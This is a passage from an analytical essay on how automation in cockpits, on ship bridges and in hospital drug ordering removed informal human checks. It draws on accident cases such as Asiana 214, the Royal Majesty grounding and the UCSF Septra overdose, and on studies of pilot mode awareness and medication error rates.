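The Southwest aircraft then stopped on the runway for 19 seconds while its crew ran up the engines because of the freezing fog. When the controller asked whether it had started its take-off, the captain answered that it was "rollin' now". The FedEx aircraft was less than a mile away. Its first officer later told investigators that the word "now" had alarmed the crew. His task was to monitor the instruments, but he looked outside out of concern about the other aircraft. At about 150 feet he saw a light and then a silhouette, and called for a go-around. The two aircraft,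 with 131 people on board, came within 150 to 170 feet of each other.

Without the party line, the FedEx crew would probably have had less reason to ask, and the first officer less reason to look up. He might have looked up anyway, so this one incident cannot establish that overhearing prevented a collision. He also shared responsibility for his own aircraft's landing, so he was not a pure bystander. But his account links what he overheard to where he looked, a link the simulator timings cannot show.

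His attempt to correct the other crew was less successful. An informal warning on the right frequency can still leave everyone unsure who should obey it. He radioed "Southwest abort", although pilots do not normally give each other such instructions. The Southwest captain did not hear it and continued the take-off. In response, the controller told the Southwest crew to turn off the runway when able, but they refused because they were already accelerating along it.

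Both events are well known because they nearly ended in disaster. They show that pilots sometimes catch errors on a shared frequency, but not how often. The incidents that Cooper's anaesthetists remembered have the same limitation.

### How far text has spread, and what replaces the voices

By 1992, crews at most major US airports could receive their route clearance as text, by data link, before departure. Prinzel and colleagues cite a forecast that 85% of air traffic messages in the busy airspace around airports would go by data link by 2030. The current share is unclear, but voice remains essential. *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the FAA plans to modernise its voice radios nine years earlier than first planned. From early 2027, private pilots will also be able to use two common flight apps to request clearances to fly on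 instruments, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Mobile Clearances Begin In 2027 For GA*.

Other sources can supply much of what crews lose. A screen can show traffic and weather and, unlike a radio call, keep the information until the pilots have time to look at it. Hansman and colleagues saw data link as an opportunity to present party-line information more reliably than the radio did. But pilots who had used TCAS disagreed about how well it could replace the party line. Of the 113 who commented in the first survey, 44 were favourable, 45 neutral and 24 unfavourable. One critic complained that TCAS drew pilots' eyes away from the window. Earlier researchers had tried copying each message to all nearby aircraft, but this gave crews more text to sort through.

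To prevent errors like the one at Austin, the NTSB recommended cockpit alerts about traffic on the runway, and equipment to track aircraft on the ground at airports that lack it. In fog, these formal monitoring systems would probably do better than overhearing. An alert can work even if a pilot is too busy to follow someone else's conversation or unwilling to question a controller, but only if its designer foresaw the hazard.

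Prinzel and colleagues preferred to keep some spoken communication. When crews received clearances as text and read them back aloud, radio traffic fell by almost half, and pilots generally rated this arrangement best for awareness and safety. Others on the frequency could again hear what an aircraft was about to do. Spoken readbacks can also help expose false messages. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that weak authentication would let an attacker text pilots a false cancellation of a clearance. If the crew had to read that message aloud, the controller would have a chance to say he had never sent it.

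## Why do crews miss what an autopilot does silently?

When controllers or first officers change something, they usually have to say so where others can hear. An autopilot can make a similar change silently. It can hold an aircraft steady while a fault grows, or switch modes without a pilot's command. Both usually leave some sign in the cockpit, but the two or three trained people there often miss it.

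### An engine loses power over the Pacific

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine slowly lost power. Donald Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) describes how the uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right and the autopilot corrected for it until it could correct no further. By then the crew did not have enough time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, and it was severely damaged.

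This is the masking that Bainbridge described in her example of a leaking tank. Some invented numbers show how much warning it can cost. Suppose an autopilot can turn the control wheel by up to 20 degrees, and a growing fault calls for one more degree every minute. For 20 minutes the aircraft flies straight and level. Then the autopilot runs out of correction and the aircraft starts to roll. A pilot flying by hand might notice at 4 degrees that he was holding the wheel over, which would leave him 16 minutes to find out why. In general, if the autopilot can apply a correction of at most *M*, the fault calls for *r* more each minute, and somebody notices when the correction reaches *a*, the warning in minutes is

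(*M* − *a*) / *r*.

A crew that watches only the aircraft's path notices nothing until *a* equals *M*, when no time is left. A slower fault gives them no extra warning, because the path still doesn't reveal the fault until that point.

Norman counts this crew among those unaware of a developing problem, but the official finding suggests they knew part of it. According to the probable cause quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985*, the captain lost control because he was preoccupied with an in-flight malfunction and failed to monitor the flight instruments. His over-reliance on the autopilot after the engine lost thrust was a contributing factor. So he apparently knew something was wrong with the aircraft, but not how much correction the autopilot was already applying or how little more it could apply.

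### A remark about a fuel gauge

Norman's other example of masking, which ended better, comes from a captain's February 1987 report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Shortly after his three-engined airliner levelled off at 35,000 feet, the flight engineer told him that the level in tank 3 was falling, even though all three engines were drawing fuel from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft then tended to roll. The flight engineer returned and reported a large amount of fuel streaming from the wing. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

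The flight engineer's catch counts as formal monitoring because watching the gauges was his job. But no alarm had sounded, and he did not know what the reading meant. He mentioned that it was odd, and the captain then looked for other oddities and noticed the wheel. Disconnecting the autopilot also helped. Unlike a bumpless transfer, it removed the correction all at once, so the pilots could feel the imbalance that the autopilot had been masking.

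The autopilots in both aircraft moved the pilots' own controls, so each crew could have seen the wheel turning. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA. The second officer missed the wheel too, although he had read the report of the original incident. Normal cockpit work distracted him, and the participants concluded that the wheel's position was not a very noticeable clue anyway. One informal trial cannot give a detection rate, but few real crews would be as well prepared as he was.

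Pilots search differently when they know there is something to find. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the FAA, describes an experiment in which researchers paused a simulated flight and told twelve Airbus pilots that a malfunction would follow. The pilots then shifted their attention from the main flight and navigation displays to the screen showing the state of the aircraft's systems. Crews who spread their attention widely and systematically diagnosed the malfunction, a fuel leak, faster and more accurately. Norman's flight engineer gave his captain a much vaguer warning, but it seems to have had a similar effect.

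### Would a human co-pilot have said something?

Norman imagines two captains, one who hands control to an autopilot and one who hands it to a first officer, who flies by hand. For the captains the two situations are much alike, since neither is now flying the plane. But if an engine gradually loses power or a fuel tank leaks, the autopilot compensates silently, whereas the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", which would alert the captain while there was still time to deal with the problem.

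Norman concludes from this that the problem is poor feedback, not automation itself. Accident rates had fallen as automation spread, and he did not want pilots to go back to flying everything by hand. He argues that designers omit feedback mainly because the device works without it. An engineer asked to build something that keeps the wings level can finish the job without adding any feedback for the crew.

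The thought experiment assumes a talkative first officer, but Norman's third case shows that people can be silent too. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after the first officer remarked that the approach was too low and the captain did not answer. The captain was incapacitated and may already have been dead of a heart attack. But he was also president of the airline, had just hired the first officer, often flew low and hardly ever answered such remarks, so his silence did not seem unusual. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

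The Cape Cod crash shows, as Norman argues, that feedback can fail without any automation, but it also weakens the contrast between a human colleague and the autopilot. A colleague gives better warnings than the autopilot only if he normally talks and the rest of the crew normally listens. Norman planned a formal experiment to compare the two situations. Without one, it is a plausible guess that a first officer would have spoken up in time.

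The moving wheels raise a harder objection, because both autopilots did give feedback in the ordinary engineering sense. Norman answers that nobody commented on the movement, so nothing drew the crew's attention to it. He is asking for a remark at the right moment, which is much more than a visible trace, and he admits that nobody knew how to build this in general. A programmer could easily write an alert for excessive wheel movement or for fuel falling in the wrong tank, but the next problem would involve some other system. Adding a separate alarm for every instrument had already produced so many unreliable warnings that they caused trouble.

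His conclusion also leaves out the loss of a crew member, although he mentions that newer airliners needed a crew of two where earlier ones had needed three. The third was the flight engineer, who noticed the fuel gauge. Automation in these cockpits therefore both masked faults and removed one of the people most likely to remark on them. Better feedback from the autopilot could make up for the engineer's absence, but only for faults that its designers had anticipated.

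### How a mode changes without a command

A modern autopilot can fly in many ways, which pilots call modes. In one mode it holds a compass heading, in another it climbs to an altitude the pilot has set, and in the most automatic modes it follows a whole route from a computer. A few letters at the top of the main flight display show which modes are active. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the aircraft is in.

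An autopilot can change modes without a command. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain that the system changes mode when it reaches a target, for example when it levels off after a climb. It can also change mode to protect the aircraft. If a pilot sets too steep a climb on a Boeing 737, the autopilot abandons the requested rate of climb and switches to a mode that keeps the speed safe.

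The 737's autothrottle, which moves the engine levers, can respond in opposite ways to the same pilot action, depending on its mode. Early in the take-off run, it pushes the levers forward to take-off thrust. If the pilot decides to stop at 40 knots and pulls the levers back, the autothrottle pushes them forward again unless he has disconnected it. At 64 knots, it changes mode and leaves the levers alone, so the pilot can move them by hand. These two situations occur a few seconds apart, and only the speed and the display distinguish them.

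A pilot's own entry can also change the mode as a side effect. When a Boeing 747-400 pilot enters a new cruising altitude, according to Sarter's review, the computer accepts it but switches to a mode in which the aircraft will not begin its descent automatically at the planned point. The pilot has to take an extra step, and nothing goes visibly wrong until the aircraft flies past that point.

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on such changes during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable experience on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers asked them which modes they expected to see next, what they would do if they had to abandon the take-off at about 40 knots, and whether the aircraft would still level off after the other pilot had pulled on the control column.

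Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together this study, their later simulator work, surveys and incident reports. Crews generally discovered their mistakes when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover.

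Woods and Sarter argue that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the pilot doesn't fully understand it, and feedback is weak. Norman's argument covers only weak feedback. Woods and Sarter also found that these surprises usually had no serious consequences, because skilled crews worked around them. They described the automation as "strong but sometimes silent", and Dekker and Woods titled their 2024 paper on the subject *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*.

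### Do pilots look at the mode display?

Sarter's review covers several studies that used eye-tracking cameras to find out why crews miss silent autopilot actions. In one, Björklund and colleagues (2006) recorded twelve professional pilots during hour-long simulated flights from Amsterdam to London in a Boeing 737. The pilots caused 247 of the 418 mode changes, and the automation caused the other 171. Pilots looked at the display within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes, and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never visually checked the remaining 40%.

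Whether a pilot or the automation caused a mode change made no significant difference to whether pilots missed it. This is surprising if crews miss automatic changes mainly because nobody asked for them. Missing an automatic change is more serious, though, because the pilot may have no idea that anything has happened. A pilot who has just pressed a button has a good idea what the new mode should be, even without confirming it.

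Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tested whether pilots recognised a wrong mode on the display, as well as whether they looked at it. Ten captains and ten first officers flew a 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles (described earlier in Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). At three points the researchers made the display show a mode that was wrong for that phase of the flight. Sarter and colleagues report that between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the display each time. Only one pilot, on one occasion, realised that the mode was wrong.

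Twenty pilots each faced three false displays, which gave them 60 chances in total to catch an error. They looked at the display on between 30 and 36 of those occasions but caught only one error. Had they looked every time, they might have caught only about two, so most of the failure was in not noticing the error after looking. On average, the pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the mode display, in glances of 0.4 seconds.

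The experiment probably overstates how bad pilots are at detecting dangerous mode changes. The researchers changed only the display, so the aircraft behaved normally. A pilot who checked the speed and altitude found nothing wrong, and ignoring the label did no harm. The second pilot was working with the experimenters, so the study does not show what an ordinary colleague might have noticed. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* adds that looking at something does not guarantee understanding it, and that people can be aware of things they have not looked at directly.

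But memory tests support the same conclusion as the false displays. Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what they remembered. The pilots recalled altitude, speed and position fairly accurately. They could say whether an automatic mode was engaged, but often not which one.

Other crews have looked at the mode display more often. In a 2015 study by Dill and Young, ten crews flew approaches with unusual weather, equipment failures and other complications. The pilot flying glanced at the display about every 9.5 seconds, and the other pilot about every 4.1 seconds. At least one of them was looking at it for about 12% of the flight. Pilots may have more reason to check during a busy approach than during an hour-long flight, and the 12% figure is higher because it counts both pilots.

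### Two people looking at the same thing

Each airliner has two pilots, and one can catch what the other misses. In Björklund's study, the pilot flying checked 56% of mode changes and the other pilot 65%, so they missed 44% and 35%. The average is about 40%, which suggests the headline figure describes individual pilots. If two pilots checked independently at these rates, together they would miss only about 15% of the changes.

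The two pilots probably do not look independently. *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) suggests that some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring resulted from parallel monitoring, in which both pilots follow the same instruments at the same time. Studies in Sarter's review found that the two pilots looked at different things during take-offs and abandoned landings, but at nearly the same things during approaches. In more recent research, described in *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* (Dolan, 2026), eye movements alone were enough to identify which pilot was flying. Their attention therefore differs enough to make a second pilot useful, but the combined miss rate is probably well above 15%.

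Looking at a colleague's instruments may help pilots catch faults. In another experiment that Sarter reviews, with six crews, researchers made the two pilots' airspeed readings drift slowly apart without telling them. The more time pilots spent checking each other's display, the sooner they found the fault. Only a comparison of the two displays could reveal the discrepancy, although more suspicious pilots may both check more and find faults sooner.

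### Why a correct display can mean nothing to a pilot

A pilot can recognise a wrong mode only by knowing which mode would be correct. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written accounts of automation that worked as designed but surprised its crew, and asked them to explain why. They analysed 178 questionnaires. All the pilots explained the take-off example, and half explained each of the others.

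| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all correct |
| --- | --- |
| Flew through the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot dialled in a lower altitude | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after take-off although the pilot had selected a turn | 48% |
| Did not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Missed the altitude limits in a programmed descent | 21% |

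Pilots did best on the radio beam example, because a person flying by hand would overshoot the beam for the same reason. The lower-altitude example has no equivalent in hand flying. As the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the autopilot switches to a levelling-off mode. If the controller then assigns an altitude the aircraft has already passed, and the pilot dials it in, the autopilot does not respond in this mode. The two hardest examples depend on flight computer calculations that pilots cannot see.

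Neither rank nor flying hours predicted which pilots could explain the events, even though captains had on average more than four times as many hours as first officers. The pilots answered a questionnaire without an aircraft to look at, so some might do better in a cockpit. But they also had time to think, which they may not have in the air.

Many professional pilots cannot explain what the autopilot's modes do, which limits how much a clearer display could help on its own. An outsider is also unlikely to catch a wrong mode, but is more likely to see its consequences, such as an aircraft sinking too fast or a ship heading for shallow water.

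Investigators often conclude that a crew should have noticed. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues cite an NTSB review of 37 crew-caused airline accidents, which found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of them. Woods and Sarter warn that it is easy to say a crew should have noticed once everybody knows which information mattered. Two accidents show more clearly what people on the scene could perceive, what they said, and why it did not help.

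### The Royal Majesty, June 1995

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

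The fault began about 52 minutes after departure, when the antenna cable of the satellite navigation (GPS) receiver separated (NTSB letter, 1997). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed since the last known point. The autopilot's software could not detect this change or the accompanying signal that the position was invalid. It therefore steered as if the estimates were satellite positions, and no longer corrected for wind, current or waves.

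The handover to dead reckoning was almost perfectly smooth. Dead reckoning starts from the last good position, so the position on the display did not jump. The ship had left around midday on the day before the grounding, so it drifted 17 miles off course in roughly a day and a half. That is an average of about half a mile an hour, too slow for anyone on board to feel.

BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* reports that the change set off a brief alarm on the bridge and put the letters "DR" on the receiver's small display. The officers missed the alarm and did not act on the letters. After that, the display kept showing plausible positions to anyone who checked where the ship was.

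The lookouts saw the first signs of trouble that did not depend on the receiver. Their duty was to report what they saw, but nobody had asked them to check the navigation. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* recounts that one sighted high red lights, which the officer on watch did not mention to the ship's master. When the master asked about an expected sighting, the officer told him it had been made. The master checked the chart and the planned track on the radar display and left the bridge. Soon afterwards the port lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead". The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing, and the next sign was a lurch as the ship struck the shoal.

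The lookouts saw something important and reported it while the ship was still afloat, which is nearly everything a bystander can do. The second officer heard them, but his position display showed the ship on course, and he apparently trusted it more than their reports. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) includes the officers' over-reliance on the bridge's automated features in the probable cause.

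The officer's inaction alone would not prove that he misunderstood the receiver's mode. Plum and Shi (2025) make this point about partly self-driving cars in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*. A driver who texts when he should be watching the road may believe the car is in a fully automatic mode, or may know it isn't and text anyway. An officer might likewise ignore a lookout because he is distracted or has heard too many unimportant reports. Here, the receiver's false positions make mode confusion the best explanation, but distraction could have contributed.

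The ship also had an independent navigation system, Loran-C, which used radio signals from land. The crew used it to work out their position after the grounding. If they had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions earlier, they would have found the error without having to understand the GPS receiver's modes. The officers could have made this comparison but had no visible reason to, and the lookouts didn't have access to it.

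### Asiana 214, July 2013

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear. The captain flying was new to the 777. An instructor sat beside him, and a relief first officer sat behind them in the observer's seat.

The aircraft was too high on its approach. NTSB investigators found that the captain selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb because the target altitude on the control panel was above the aircraft's current altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engine levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled the speed. The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

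The captain had pressed one button and moved two levers for good reasons, and the new mode was a side effect of the combination. He could reasonably have expected the autothrottle to add power when the speed fell to its target, because it normally did. As with the Royal Majesty's receiver, nothing seemed wrong at first. The speed was supposed to be falling, and at 500 feet above the airport the aircraft had only just slowed to the correct approach speed of 137 knots. But the engines were still idling, so the speed kept falling.

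The relief first officer saw that they were descending too fast and called out "sink rate" several times. He was well qualified but close to being a bystander, since he was not one of the two pilots responsible for the landing. Like the lookouts on the Royal Majesty, he had a clear sign of the problem and spoke up. The captain acknowledged the call.

But the call warned of the descent, which a pilot can slow by raising the nose, adding power or doing both. If the engines are idling and he only raises the nose, the aircraft loses speed. A working autothrottle would have added the power automatically. In HOLD it would not, so a captain who raised the nose as usual could make the loss of speed, the more dangerous problem, worse.

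The relief first officer could have prevented this by calling out the speed or the idle thrust. But to understand why either mattered before the speed became dangerously low, he would have had to notice one word on the mode display and remember what it meant for the autothrottle. The results of Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens suggest that few pilots would do both. At about 200 feet the crew realised they were too low and too slow, but they began to abandon the landing only below 100 feet, when the aircraft no longer had the speed or power to climb away.

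Unlike most of these flights, this one had a third person watching, as did the flight with the fuel leak. In the fuel leak, the flight engineer pointed out a reading he couldn't explain, and his captain investigated. On this flight, "sink rate" sounded like a complete diagnosis and required a quick correction, so it gave the captain no particular reason to ask what the engines were doing.

Accident reports seldom record the remarks that helped crews catch problems, but some researchers now study successes as well. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) compares how crews deal with surprises, including those they handle well. Such observations could eventually show how often a casual comment leads a crew to the cause of a problem, as it did during the fuel leak.

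## What checks were lost when medical orders stopped passing through people?

The captain in the fuel leak learned of the fault because a colleague mentioned an odd reading. Paper drug orders once gave many hospital staff the chance to make such a remark, because several people read the order, copied it or counted out the tablets before the drug reached the patient. With computerised order entry, the doctor types the order and software delivers it to the pharmacist and the nurse. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 9% of US general hospitals had basic electronic records with this feature in 2008 and 44% in 2012. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the move to electronic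 records as now nearly universal.

### The route of a drug order

Suppose a doctor means to order one tablet and enters ten. Hospitals differ in the details, but the order typically travels like this:

| Stage | On paper | By computer | Who could query it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering | The doctor writes in the chart, often on the ward | The doctor types at any terminal, and software may show a warning | A nurse standing nearby, if the doctor is on the ward |
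| Copying | A clerk or nurse copies the order and sends it to the pharmacy | Software sends it | On paper, whoever copies it |
| Review | A pharmacist reads the order and may retype it | A pharmacist approves it on a screen | The pharmacist |
| Dispensing | Pharmacy staff count out ten tablets | Staff or a robot pack ten tablets | Whoever counts them |
| Giving the drug | A nurse compares the tablets with the chart | A nurse may also scan a barcode | The nurse and the patient |

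The computer always removes the clerk who copies the order from this route, and sometimes the person who counts tablets. The doctor may also no longer be within earshot of the nurse. The pharmacist's review is formal monitoring whether the order is on paper or on screen, and the nurse who gives the drug also has a duty to check it, at least against the order. The clerk, the person counting tablets and the patient are closer to bystanders.

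Extra people can also add mistakes. The physician who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel mentions in a commentary, *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), that the paper route could have up to 50 steps. In two American studies from 1995, copying accounted for 11–12% of medication errors, according to the summary *Percent of medication errors occurring within the four stages of the medication process*. Software that sends the doctor's own words to the pharmacy prevents most of these copying errors.

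### How many errors people caught on paper

Both of those studies came from a team that included Lucian Leape and David Bates, who followed 4,031 adult admissions to 11 units at two Boston hospitals for six months in 1993. Nurses and pharmacists reported incidents, and investigators also read the patients' charts. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995) reports 70 preventable injuries from drugs and another 194 errors that could have injured someone but did not. Staff intercepted 83 of those 194 before the patient received the drug, or about 31% of all 264 dangerous errors the researchers knew about.

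How likely staff were to catch an error depended heavily on where it began. They intercepted 48% of errors made at the ordering stage and none of those made while giving the drug. An ordering error still had to pass through every later stage, where someone might notice it, but when a nurse picked up the wrong syringe, usually only the patient was left to catch the mistake.

A companion paper by Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Systems analysis of adverse drug events* (2011), examined the causes of these errors. Later writers often quote it for the finding that nurses intercepted 86% of medication errors. This must be the nurses' share of the errors caught, not of all errors, since staff as a whole caught fewer than half. Pharmacists and everyone else would then account for the other 14% of catches.

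Even the 48% is uncertain. The true rate could be higher, because a nurse who asked "did you mean one?" and got the doctor to correct the chart may not have reported the error. It could also be lower, because errors that nobody noticed and that did no visible harm would not have been counted. The researchers also did not separate errors that people caught during a required check from those they caught by chance.

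### Conversations that the computer replaced

The sociologist Ross Koppel and his colleagues studied a 750-bed teaching hospital after doctors there had begun typing their orders. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) draws on interviews, focus groups, observation and a survey of 261 junior doctors, and describes 22 ways in which the ordering system made errors more likely.

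A short conversation might have prevented some of these errors. The ordering screen listed drugs in the sizes that the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy kept 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors mistook that for the usual dose. In the previous three months, 73% of the doctors had used the screen to work out a low dose of a drug they did not often prescribe. Asking a pharmacist would have been slower, but the pharmacist would have known that 10 mg was only the size of the tablets in stock.

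In other cases, staff still left the old reminder, but in a place where doctors no longer looked. Approval for an antibiotic generally lapsed after three days, so on the second day staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. Doctors now ordered from the electronic chart and missed the sticker. In the survey, 83% of respondents had seen an unintended gap in antibiotic treatment within three months. Some gaps continued indefinitely because people who noticed them couldn't tell whether a doctor had meant to stop the drug.

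Junior doctors told the researchers that the system also encouraged them to leave allergies to the pharmacists, because it displayed allergy warnings only after the doctor had placed the order. The pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. They still telephoned about doubtful orders, though both sides found that the calls caused tension. Electronic ordering therefore did not end the pharmacists' check, and may have made doctors rely on it more.

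The computer system even created some conversations between doctors and nurses. Recording a dose on the computer took so long that nurses entered up to 60% of doses late, so doctors who needed to know the true time of a dose went to find the nurse and ask.

Koppel and colleagues had no paper-based hospital for comparison, and their survey counted reported risks, not injuries. Critics quoted by American Medical News (2005) objected that the researchers had studied only one hospital, which no longer used the system, and that the software dated from the late 1960s. Better screens could fix many of the 22 problems, as the researchers themselves argued. Interviews can also mislead researchers about causes. Early research of this kind suggested that doctors ordered for the wrong patient because they clicked on a neighbouring name. Spector and colleagues report that later researchers telephoned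 doctors shortly after such errors and found that misplaced clicks explained only 10.6% of them, while interruptions explained 80.6%.

Ash, Berg and Coiera (2004), in *Some unintended consequences of information technology in health care*, made a more general criticism that is not limited to old screen designs. They divided the errors they had observed into those of entering and retrieving information and those of communication and coordination. They argued that designers tend to treat communication as a transfer of information. A doctor who has typed an order may then assume that the nurse knows about it, and miss the doubt the nurse would have shown in person. Their study was qualitative, so it gives no frequencies. *Rethinking the electronic health record through the quadruple aim* recounts an analysis of ten technology projects in Quebec, which found that some health workers felt isolated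 because they had fewer informal corridor discussions with colleagues. Neither paper shows how many errors such discussions used to catch.

### Thirty-nine pills at UCSF

The best-known failure of these checks occurred in 2013 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old patient, was due to take one 160 mg tablet of Septra, an antibiotic he took regularly, but received about 39 times that dose. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, later described the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

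A required cross-check with the pharmacist led the doctor to re-enter the order. The doctor typed 160, but the field was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a boy of about 38.5 kg, this made 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets. This mistake is hard to make by hand, because the doctor would have had to write out the absurd number.

The software warned the doctor about the dose, and then the pharmacist, but the doctor confirmed the order and the pharmacist approved it. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), clinicians at the hospital saw so many trivial warnings that they often dismissed them, and the system did not distinguish serious errors from minor ones.

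A robot then packed the tablets. Skeptical Scalpel points out that a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets by hand would probably have asked about them. Of all the layers, this is the clearest case of automation removing a person who might have spoken up even though they had no duty to.

WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that the nurse had doubts. But the head nurse was busy, and when the nurse scanned the barcode, the computer confirmed that 39 pills were correct. The scanner could only check that the packets matched the order, which they did. The nurse unwrapped the pills, which filled half a cup, and Garcia swallowed them all. She later told Wachter she had thought he was a good kid for taking so many.

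Garcia may have known better than anyone how many of these tablets he normally took, but he was a patient following a nurse's instructions. The staff discovered the overdose when he complained of anxiety, confusion and feeling "numb all over", according to MDedge. Hours after taking the pills, he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

Almost nothing in this chain was hidden. Two warnings had appeared on screens, and half a cup of tablets was an obvious sign of the error. A person was still involved at every step except the robot's. The Hospitalist attributes the outcome to trust in the electronic record, which fits the order of events, since each person could take the previous approval to mean that somebody had already considered the dose.

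Checkers who rely on one another's approval may catch little more than one of them would alone. The barcode made this worse in one respect, because it gave a nurse who had begun to judge for herself a reason to stop doing so.

### Fewer errors and fewer injuries overall

Studies that counted errors suggest that patients were not safer with paper orders, a question that a single overdose cannot settle. Nuckols and colleagues pooled 16 comparisons of computerised and paper ordering in hospitals. Medication errors were 54% less common with computerised ordering (risk ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.60). Preventable injuries from drugs were 53% less common in the six studies that also counted them (risk ratio 0.47, interval 0.31 to 0.71).

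Thirteen of the 16 studies compared a hospital before and after the change, so other improvements could have contributed to the results, which ranged from 84% fewer errors to twice as many. The review also excluded children, which matters because doctors calculate many children's doses from weight, as they did at UCSF.

Another problem is that seven of the 16 studies counted errors through pharmacists' routine review of orders, which missed any error the pharmacists overlooked. If typed orders had made mistakes harder to notice, these studies would have recorded an improvement. The injury figures are more trustworthy on this point because five of the six studies that measured injuries relied on reviews of medical records or orders beyond the routine pharmacist check, and an injury leaves evidence even if nobody noticed the bad order.

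The bias could also run the other way. In two of the pooled studies, recorded errors rose while injuries fell. Nuckols and colleagues suggest that the computer may have replaced dangerous errors with harmless ones, such as duplicate orders, or may have made errors easier to detect. A typed order is legible, and a pharmacist can see it immediately instead of waiting for a sheet of paper.

### Two children's hospitals, two results

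Deaths are harder to miss than errors, but studies of deaths disagree. *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation of a commercially sold computerized physician order entry system* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reported that the death rate among children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital rose from 2.8% to 6.6% after the hospital introduced a commercial ordering system. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that the monthly death rate at a children's hospital at Stanford fell by about 20% after computerised ordering began.

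According to the Pittsburgh paper, staff had previously been able to order drugs while a sick child was still on the way, but the new system would not accept orders until the child had been registered. Entering an order also took longer, and doctors at computers had fewer chances to speak with the nurse at the bedside. The delays alone could have caused deaths, so the increase cannot be attributed to the lost conversations. Both studies compared two periods at a single hospital, and the Pittsburgh study covered only the first five months after the change, when staff were still learning the system. The contrast between the two studies suggests that how a hospital introduces such a system can matter more than typing the orders.

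### Fewer errors, but harder ones to see

Total errors can fall while the typical remaining error becomes harder to notice, even if staff are as attentive as before. A computer system that requires doctors to fill in every box can remove many errors that look wrong on the page, such as a missing dose or an illegible word, but it can also add errors that look like ordinary orders.

Here is an invented example, with the catch rate on paper set at the 48% from Boston. Colleagues catch 55% of obvious errors and 20% of disguised ones under both systems:

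| | Paper | Computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious errors made | 80 | 20 |
| Disguised errors made | 20 | 25 |
| Errors caught | 48 | 16 |
| Obvious errors reaching patients | 36 | 9 |
| Disguised errors reaching patients | 16 | 20 |

Errors fall by 55%, and the number reaching patients falls from 52 to 29, so patients are better off unless the errors that look normal are much more dangerous. But colleagues now catch only 36% of errors, down from 48%, and most of the errors they miss look normal. Someone who counted catches would mistake the drop for carelessness among staff.

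The same figures limit how much the loss of informal catches could matter. With paper orders, 52 of every 100 ordering errors reached the patient. If computerized ordering cuts those 100 errors to 46, as the pooled estimate suggests, fewer would reach patients even if nobody caught any of them. This assumes that the errors are equally serious in both systems and that the estimate, which covers all stages, applies to ordering.

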